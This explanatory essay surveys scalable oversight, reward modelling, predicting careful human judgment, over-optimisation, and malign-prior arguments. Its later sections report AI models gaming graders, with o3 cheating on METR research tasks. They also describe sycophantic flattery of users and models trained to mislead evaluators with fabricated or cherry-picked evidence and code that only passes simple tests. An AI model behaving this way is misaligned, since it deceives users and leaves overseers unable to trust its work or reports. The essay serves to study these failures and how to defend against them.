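*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses questions that span several fields but can't be divided into steps. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. The method sends each multiple-choice question to one randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the option from their own field is correct. The answer is usually no, which rules out only that option.

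These partial answers are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Let K be the number of options and q the share of questions on which the system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option, and a wrong answer avoids it by chance two times in three. A system that is right 70% of the time therefore avoids it in 70% + 30% × ⅔ = 90% of cases.

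Each label carries less information, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options, that is about 3.9 times as many for a system that is right 70% of the time and 7.7 times as many for one that is right 30% of the time. Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, and also used the estimated accuracy as a training signal to improve AI agents. The method depends on having a list of options that includes the right answer, with a reliable specialist for each option. A diagnosis can meet these conditions, but the design of a transit system can't, because nobody can list all the possible designs and most of the difficulty lies in weighing one specialist's concerns against another's.

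A person's own wishes may be easier to divide. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. Their system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers that they don't care or don't know. The system then updates its record of what the user wants and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes the specification.

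They tested this on 37 projects based on real websites, with a language model playing the user. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that the finished specification met.

| Model writing the specification | No questions asked | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

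Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's gain with the tree over ordinary conversation. But Gemini wrote worse specifications after ordinary conversation than when it asked no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the tree's gain was 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The advantage was larger in finished websites, which a language model graded at 0.338 without questions and 0.656 with the tree.

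The tree works partly because its pieces depend on each other. The user sees one small choice at a time, but the system keeps every earlier answer and uses them all to select the next question. A user may well know which sign-in page they prefer without understanding the rest of the project. The system still has to account for how the choices fit together, and the user can judge whether it has done so only from the finished specification.

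## Learning to predict careful human judgment

Training on human judgment usually requires a model that can predict it, whether people judge a whole project or one small decision within it. The most common kind is a reward model trained on comparisons, in which people see two outputs and choose the better one. This is easier than scoring each output out of ten, and it doesn't matter if some people score more generously than others.

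### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model gives each output a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

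Suppose people compare summaries of a report, and 80% prefer A to B (odds of 4 to 1) while 75% prefer B to C (odds of 3 to 1). The difference between two summaries' scores should equal the natural logarithm of the odds, so A should lead B by ln 4 = 1.39 and B should lead C by ln 3 = 1.10. A then leads C by about 2.48, and the formula predicts that 92% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that reads the text, so it can score summaries that nobody has judged.

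The formula treats choosing a worse output as a random mistake. If 80% of people choose A because it sounds confident, but an hour of checking would have shown them that B is correct, the model accurately learns their quick judgment that A is better.

### Why slow judgments are scarce

Developers could collect slow judgments instead, but Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* points out that a single one could take five hours of thought and research, which is 600 times as long as a 30-second comparison. Nobody can collect the verdict a person would reach after ideal reflection. A model can only extrapolate towards it from shorter stretches of thought, and nobody can check the result.

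A cheaper plan is to collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and learn when the fast ones are good enough. Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk about an early version of this work, illustrated it with a judge called Alice, who estimates how likely political statements are to be true:

| Statement | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | After long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
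| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice's first guess about Sharia law is as good as her last, so collecting a slow judgment on that question would be wasteful. On the Keynesian question, her judgment even after nine minutes doesn't indicate what her final one will be.

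*RLHS* (2025) tries to improve human ratings without waiting for real outcomes. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it is rating their own forecast of how it will turn out. The method instead simulates what happens next and collects the rating afterwards. The paper argues that this generally reduces misalignment. However, the rating then depends on how well the AI system models the world. MONA's designers preferred to keep simulated results from the overseer, because an agent can reach a good result by a bad method.

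### The experiment of 2018

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether machine learning could predict careful human judgments on two kinds of question. In the estimation task, participants gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. In the political task, they gave the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. Participants could search the web in the political task but not in the estimation task.

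Participants judged each question three times. For estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so the slow judgment came after at most eight minutes. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 political statements. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

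The algorithms had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had held back. The score was the mean squared error, so predicting 70% for someone who answered 90% gave a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. To imitate a project that could collect only a few slow judgments, the researchers also deleted most of the slow judgments from the training data, leaving about 10% in one version and 3% in another.

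| Method | Political, all slow labels | Political, 10% | Political, 3% | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, 10% | Estimation, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Neural network, linear in time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
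| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

On estimates, the regression with all the slow labels had 29% lower error than always guessing 50%. On political statements, its error was 10% lower. With only 3% of the slow labels, it kept more than half of that gain, which modestly supports the idea that fast judgments can replace most slow ones. But the regression did not use the identity of the person answering or the text of the question. It relied on other judgments of the same question, so it would have no data to use for new questions, where a predictor of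 human judgment is most useful.

Two of the methods in the table had access to the correct answers. The first predicted 100% for true statements and 0% for false ones, and it did worse than guessing 50% because people hedge. If someone gives a true statement a probability of 60%, a guess of 50% is off by 0.1 and a guess of 100% is off by 0.4. The second method predicted the average answer that people give to true statements or to false ones, and on the political task it beat every method that lacked the correct answers. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that a model able to work out the truth would also predict people better.

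They concluded that their dataset was probably a poor test. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, partly because people could stop early and extra work often didn't help. They also could not distinguish differences in skill from noise. The median participant answered only five questions, and they could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms could not learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

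Evans and colleagues suggested using tasks that reward longer work, collecting many more answers from each person, and asking about preferences as well as facts. They had tried one preference question, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. In an earlier pilot with paid participants, according to Evans, the share of correct answers about political statements rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest. Squared error tended to get worse, however, because people became overconfident, so a few more minutes of thought can make a judgment a worse target for a model to predict.

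### Language models as predictors of people

In 2018, the researchers could not train language models on so little data without overfitting. Today's models start with a great deal of information about what people think, and social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents.

Language models do fairly well at predicting how groups of people will respond. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues gathered 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, with and without each treatment, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and its predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies unpublished when its training data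 ended. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two messages works better, but an approval-directed agent multiplies predicted ratings by probabilities and can choose the wrong action if the ratings are too extreme.

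An overseer is an individual, and individuals are harder to predict than groups. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the background and earlier answers of people in a long-running Dutch survey, then tested them on the same people's later answers. The models matched the overall distribution of answers better than they matched each person's answers. They did best where most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare opinions.

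A model can have a low average error and still fail to tell people apart. For example, a model that predicts 3 for everyone on a five-point scale is never wrong by more than 2. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem on personality questionnaires, where many models stayed near the population average or their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

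Training a model to be a good assistant seems to make it worse at imitating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments, which found this effect and found that it grows with each generation of models. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites work by Suh and colleagues in which training on human answers cut the gap between predicted and real distributions of answers by up to 46%. Another option, which *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines, is to collect real answers from some people, measure how the model's predictions differ from them, and use the difference to correct its other predictions. An overseer who rates a random sample of decisions would supply the data for such a correction.

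### First reactions and considered verdicts

Most of these studies compare predictions with the answers people give straight away. Researchers have used deliberative polls to test whether models can also predict what people think after deliberating. These polls survey people before and after they study and discuss balanced material.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. Wali and Tayyab gave models each voter's profile and the balanced briefing, and asked the same questions before and after the briefing. The voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10.

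| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Three models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, one moved the wrong way, and one hardly moved. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Irrelevant reading changed the simulated voters more than three times as much as deliberation changed the real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the real voters had also met for discussions, while the models had only read.

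Newer models did not do clearly better. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after the information stage and 59.2% after the three-day session. Six models, including two versions of GPT-6, each played 498 of the original survey respondents. Initial simulated support ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, and after simulated discussion all six produced a majority for stopping.

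The results were similar when each agent could see only its own contributions, even though agents in the full discussions answered one another and changed their minds. When the researchers gave agents a single argument against their position, 81% to 93% switched sides if it was labeled as their own previous statement. Fewer switched if it was attributed to another participant than if it had no source. The agents seem to have been following their own transcript more than weighing reasons. This may also explain why the simulated advisers in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) hardly ever changed their minds after stating a position.

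Both polls concern contested political questions, and the simulated people had only a handful of attributes each. Jang and colleagues note that their simulated discussion was much simpler than the real session, which had experts and moderators. Neither team trained a model on considered answers. The results are good evidence against asking an ordinary chatbot to play a person who has thought for three days, but they provide little evidence about a model trained on a few thousand considered judgments from one overseer. On factual questions, such a model might do well simply by finding the right answer, which a careful person would probably reach too, but that shortcut isn't available for questions of value.

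### Telling values from mistakes

Even a perfect prediction of everything a person would do or say does not reveal what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

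Take the clerk who pays every invoice at once, including the one with suspicious bank details. At least three explanations fit:

| What the clerk wants | How the clerk chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the company's money safe | Sensibly, but without ever thinking of fraud |
| To pay every invoice at once | Always takes the action he wants most |
| To leave every invoice unpaid | Always takes the action he wants least |

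Watching the clerk for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations can be made to fit whatever he does. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity is much worse than the missing constant in the Bradley-Terry scores, which doesn't affect which output is better.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Here that favours the wrong ones. A realistic account of the clerk has to describe his blind spots, while "he wants whatever he does" needs no such description. The exact opposite of the realistic account is also about as simple. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

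(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and two minus signs turn everything the person values into something they hate without changing any prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this for any reasonable way of measuring simplicity, though nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

They conclude that a system needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, assumes that people usually choose what they value more and err at random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman made more detailed assumptions in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their program inferred people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their tendency to favour immediate rewards. A few observed actions often fit several explanations, much as they do for human observers.

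Predicting judgments avoids part of the problem, because an approval-directed agent can predict a person's verdict without working out the values behind it. But its designers still make an assumption when they choose which verdict it should predict. If they treat the slower judgment as better, they assume that people who change their minds after more thought are correcting a mistake. The overconfident participants in the earlier pilot show that this isn't always true.

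### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Some mistakes in human judgment come from wrong beliefs about what the AI system did. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp, so people approved and the robot learned to hover. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgment of what the person believed they saw. A developer who knew that the person thought they saw a grasp could then conclude that the person values grasping.

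They assume that a person cares about a fixed list of features and that the value of a piece of behaviour is a weighted sum:

true value = Σ (how much of each feature is present) × (how much the person values it)

feedback = Σ (how much of each feature the person believes is present) × (how much they value it)

In the basic version, they also assume that the developer knows the features, what the person believes about each thing they are shown, and the exact score they give it.

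One of their examples concerns code with security holes. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5, and that other examples have already shown the developer what working code is worth. The reviewer then scores two programs:

| Program | What it contains | What the reviewer believes it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working code with a hole | Working code with a hole | −3 |
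| 2 | Working code with a hole | Working code | 2 |

A reward model given only the programs' contents has two scores for the same contents, −3 and 2. It predicts their average, −0.5, which makes the value of a hole only −2.5. A model that is also given the reviewer's beliefs can treat the second score as a score for working code and recover the hole's correct value, −5. It then correctly scores Program 2 at −3, although the reviewer liked it.

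This fails if the reviewer never notices a hole in any program. Their scores then don't depend on how they value holes, so the feedback is equally consistent with a reward function that rewards holes and one that penalizes them. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback leaves undetermined exactly those differences in values that would never change it. No ambiguity remains if the features of any possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of the features the person believed the examples had. People can therefore misjudge many examples, as long as they sometimes notice every kind of problem that matters. But a system doing work far beyond human understanding could have flaws that no person ever notices.

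Nobody has an exact list of the features a person cares about, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can express everything the true one can and leaves nothing undetermined. They suggest building this broader model from a large AI model. The developer would fit a reward function to the AI model's internal representation of what the person believes, then apply the same function to its representation of what really happened. Using comparisons instead of scores would weaken the guarantee, because comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. That constant is harmless only if the total strength of the features is the same in every case.

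The hardest step is getting an AI model to represent what a person would believe, including their blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and ran no experiments. The deliberative polls give some reason to doubt prompting, since models told to answer as particular people often misjudged how those people would respond to new information.

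## How predictions of human judgment become distorted

A model can predict an overseer's verdicts well on average and still lead an agent to bad choices. Ryan Carey worries that an approval-directed agent may pick an action the model has overrated. This risk becomes more serious as the agent searches over more actions. In over-optimisation, the predicted score keeps rising after the true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

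### How a search selects the model's errors

Let V be the rating that an overseer would give a design after long thought, and E the error in the model's prediction:

predicted score = V + E

Suppose the true value V and the error E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because V and E vary equally, on average half of any high score is error. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs, that design has a predicted score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3.

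| Designs considered | Predicted score of the chosen design | Its true value | True value of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The overestimate grows with every row, but the agent's choice still improves. Errors of this kind waste some of the search but don't make it harmful.

Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model also has a one-in-1,000 chance of overrating any design by 20 points. Among 100 designs there is probably no such error, but among 1,000 there is a 63% chance of at least one. Increasing the number of designs from 100 to 1,000 raises the chosen design's average predicted score from about 5 to about 15, while its average true value falls from about 1.6 to about 1.0.

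Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high predicted score while doing no better than before training. This can happen even if training penalises the agent for moving away from its original behaviour. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

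The best-known measurements are from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, who would have been too expensive to ask so often. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers simply chose the best of many outputs, the large model's score closely followed

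true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the language model originally produced, α is the initial gain, and β is how quickly errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping training earlier.

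To stop at the peak, a developer has to know where it is. Gao and colleagues knew because a program supplied the true score. On a task that people can't judge, the developer would see only the other score, which keeps rising past the peak.

Developers can also collect new feedback on the improved model, retrain the reward model, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models matched the true preferences more closely, though the gains also shrank. If a model over-optimised early, continuing to train it in later rounds often failed to repair the damage. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable but limited how far training could go. Iterated amplification starts each round from the last model, so it may have the same problem,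 although the experiment, unlike amplification, gave the evaluators no help.

Another remedy is to select less strictly. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor proposes that an agent choose at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of options instead of taking the top one. With 1,000 designs, the true value then averages about 1.2 with or without the 20-point errors. Compared with picking the top score, this gives up nearly half the gain if there are no such errors, but does better if there are.

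A developer can also train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. According to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models sometimes all make the same mistake.

### Whether an agent built to satisfy a grader looks for its mistakes

In the numerical example, the agent finds the grader's errors by accident. Some critics of approval-directed agents expect such an agent to look for these errors deliberately. If it is built to get high marks from a grader, it can get them with a plan that fools the grader as well as with a good plan, so it has a reason to study how the grader works.

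The critics contrast this with an agent that wants diamonds, which also compares plans by predicting their results but would not get any diamonds by fooling its own prediction. They argue that training history matters too, because agents learn to think of plans like those that earned reward before. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman, for example, differ in the plans they think of, as well as in how they grade them. An agent rewarded for high marks will have learned a good deal about the grader and will easily think of plans for exploiting it.

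Defenders reply that both agents choose plans using a model that can be wrong. They add that a careful grader can give a plan a low mark if it sees that the plan would later deceive or replace the grader, so they think critics need to show that graders will be especially bad at noticing this. They also ask how anyone would train an agent to have the right values, since a child praised for hard work might come to value difficulty itself and enrol in ever harder courses while getting worse grades.

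The critics also point out that training does not reliably find the highest-scoring behaviour, so a trained agent may not be a perfect score-maximiser. The defenders accept this but don't see why it would make one design safer than the other. By the end of one exchange, both sides thought either kind of agent would be hard to get right and disagreed mainly about how much harder the grader-based one would be.

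METR, which evaluates frontier models, has since measured how often a model exploits a grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might be partly because o3 had access to the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this sort of cheating, it answered no every time.

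This supports the critics' claim that models trained for high scores learn to exploit scoring, but it also shows that they don't do so everywhere. It provides less evidence about the alternative of training an agent to value the right things. That training still has to reward the agent for something, which usually requires a grader.

### Accurate predictions of mistaken verdicts

More data doesn't help a reward model if the ratings it learns from are wrong. Suppose that a model can write in a plain style or a persuasive one:

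| | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 70% | 60% |
| Correct answers that raters accept | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 30% | 65% |
| All answers that raters accept | 72% | 83% |

A reward model that predicts these raters perfectly will give higher scores to the persuasive style, even though answers in that style are less accurate. The raters' approval also becomes a less reliable sign that an answer is correct, since the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from about 13% to 31%.

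Flattery is the most familiar distortion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on pairs of replies to users who held a false belief. The reward model scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake did better, but for the hardest misconceptions, the reward model still scored agreement higher nearly half the time. Human raters also sometimes preferred the flattering reply, so the reward model's scores were not simply errors in predicting human judgment.

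OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot much more flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback also misled OpenAI during testing, when trials with a small number of users looked good, though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off.

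*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training models on human ratings affects evaluators' error rates. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long text. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18.3. The trained models made up or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests and were harder to read.

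The size of this effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the code and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one experiment, they did not find the effect. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The evidence for flattery is stronger, because some of it comes from a product many people used.

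Evaluators can be more likely to notice a mistake when they judge more slowly, see simulated consequences or get help from other models, and Lang and Forré's method tries to correct for what an evaluator believed. But to tell whether these remedies work, a developer has to compare the new verdicts with something more reliable. Wen and colleagues could do this because they knew the correct answers. In amplification, the helper models may also have learned from people's ratings, so their advice for correcting a flattering answer may be flattering too.

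### Predictions that change what they predict

An overseer who reads a prediction of their own verdict may change the verdict to match. Suppose a committee must approve or reject a bridge design, and a model forecasts the chance of approval. If the members read that approval is 95% likely, they assume the design has passed some earlier check and approve it 95% of the time. If they read 5%, they assume it failed one and approve it 5% of the time. If they read 60%, they examine the design themselves, as they would with no forecast, and approve it 60% of the time.

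| Forecast that the committee reads | Chance that it then approves | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 |

All three forecasts are accurate. Ordinary scoring compares the forecast with what happened, so it doesn't take into account whether the bridge is safe and can't penalise the model for having caused the result. It even favours the two extreme forecasts, because they make the committee easier to predict.

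In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study scoring rules that normally reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. They show that when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring report generally doesn't match what the forecaster expects to happen once people have read it. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best report close to a self-consistent forecast, provided the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Such rules also wouldn't help the committee, which has three self-consistent forecasts to choose from.

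This incentive arises when overseers see a model's predictions before giving the verdicts that train it, or when developers keep whichever model turned out most accurate in use. Training on a fixed record of old verdicts doesn't create it, because the model's predictions can't change those verdicts.

As a remedy, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. A random device occasionally seals a forecast, the committee decides without seeing it, and the developer then scores the forecast against the decision. In the bridge example, forecasting 60% gives an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.36 for a forecast of 95% and 0.54 for one of 5%. The model therefore does best by predicting what the committee would decide on its own.

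Christiano's scheme of rating a small random sample can work the same way, provided the person gives the rating without seeing the prediction. This protection is incomplete if the person has already read many of the model's other predictions or learns of another copy's forecast on the same question. The answer may also be less useful. For example, a forecast that a bank would probably fail if nobody read the forecast doesn't tell the bank's directors what will happen now that they have read it. This matters less for predicted judgment, because the developer usually wants an uninfluenced verdict.

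### Hostile hypotheses

A prediction can also go wrong because of the explanations that the predictor considers. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Shorter programs count for more:

weight = 2^−(length in bits)

Theorists call this weighting the universal prior. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The predictor discards programs that don't fit the data and averages the predictions of the rest. No computer could do this, but it is a common model of ideal learning.

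In 2016 Christiano argued that such a predictor might give most of its weight to programs run by agents who want to steer it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes the same argument at greater length. A short program can describe a whole universe with simple laws. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules, produces complicated patterns. Intelligent life would arise from the laws of some of these universes, so the program wouldn't need to describe it.

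Christiano retells the argument as a story in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics is about as simple as a small computer program. It concludes that it may exist only as a hypothesis inside a predictor in another universe. It cares about what happens in that universe, so it works out what data such predictors are likely to receive and writes the same data into its own world, where a simple program might read it out. The copies match the real data up to an important decision, then differ in whatever way serves the civilisation.

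The competing program simulates our universe and reads out the real data, for instance from a camera. It has to specify which camera, and cameras are not built to be easy for such a program to find. The civilisation can choose places that a short program would find easily, such as the most energetic events in its universe, and can use many at once. If the civilisation has only a 1% probability of making the attempt, that reduces the weight by only about seven bits (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6).

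A critic objects that the civilisation can't know how its universe's program produces output. If the program has 80 output instructions and each could be any of three things, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and picking the right one takes about 127 bits of information, however intelligent the civilisation is. The critic adds that sensible agents don't flip a coin and then act as if they had learned the answer. For example, a sensible agent choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 wouldn't flip a coin to decide whether to believe the gamble will pay 0 or 1.

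Christiano accepts the limit on guessing but says it applies equally to the honest program, since almost none of those possibilities would read out a camera either. The comparison then depends on whether more of the weight falls on outputs that a civilisation can control or on a particular camera. He thinks the civilisation has a huge advantage because it is trying to get its signals picked out. Its signals are harder to pick out because it comes later in history and has more going on around it, but he considers these effects small. Nobody has calculated the lengths of the two programs, so both sides are relying on estimates.

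*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic, who used to think that an ideal predictor that gave weight to the possibility of living in a simulation would be right to do so. The sceptic now accepts that the predictor's reasoning is flawed. It isn't built to expect that a computer inside the world is running it, so finding itself there looks like a strange coincidence. A civilisation that copies only the data of decision-makers would explain the coincidence. Wei Dai, quoted in the post, adds that one such civilisation could run a trillion simulations of our world, each with about as much weight as the real one, which would make up for about 40 bits of extra complexity.

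The guess in the post is still that the universal prior is probably not hostile in practice, because the attack depends on several conditions. The other universe has to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain agents who care about universes they will never see. Our own universe should also be computable and preferably simple. Each important moment that passes without interference is further evidence against the hypothesis.

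A separate objection is that a civilisation inside one of the programs can't run the full predictor that contains it, so it has to understand the predictor well enough to control it with much less computing power. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether this is possible. One reply is that such gaps are common, because there are nearly always ways to solve the same problem with more or less computing power.

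One commenter on the sceptic's post proposes avoiding the problem by considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. Such a predictor is computable in principle, and its total error is guaranteed to exceed that of any of these programs by at most about that program's length in bits. But a program that simulates our universe would take far too long to run to be included. The predictor would have to rely on faster approximations, and one of these might be another predictor with goals of its own.

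The guarantee does not rule this out. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to a program's loss, so the guarantee allows about 50 such errors. A hostile program could predict well for years and make these errors only on the decisions it aimed to influence.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, makes a related argument that doesn't require an idealised predictor. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of an AI system, so the real system couldn't tell whether it was one of them. With 999 simulated copies, a system that thought it was equally likely to be any of the copies or the original would assign only a 0.1% probability to being real. This matters if the system's goals refer to whatever causes its inputs, such as the programmers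 at a keyboard, because the superintelligence could try to take their place. An approval-directed agent may be vulnerable because it has to work out whose approval it is predicting. Yudkowsky advises avoiding such a contest with a superintelligence if at all possible.

Some people answer that an agent could adopt a policy of ignoring simulators, which would leave them nothing to gain. Others reply that the agent would start to predict that most of its available actions lead to disaster. It would have no other beliefs to act on, so it would not experience the attack as a threat it could refuse.

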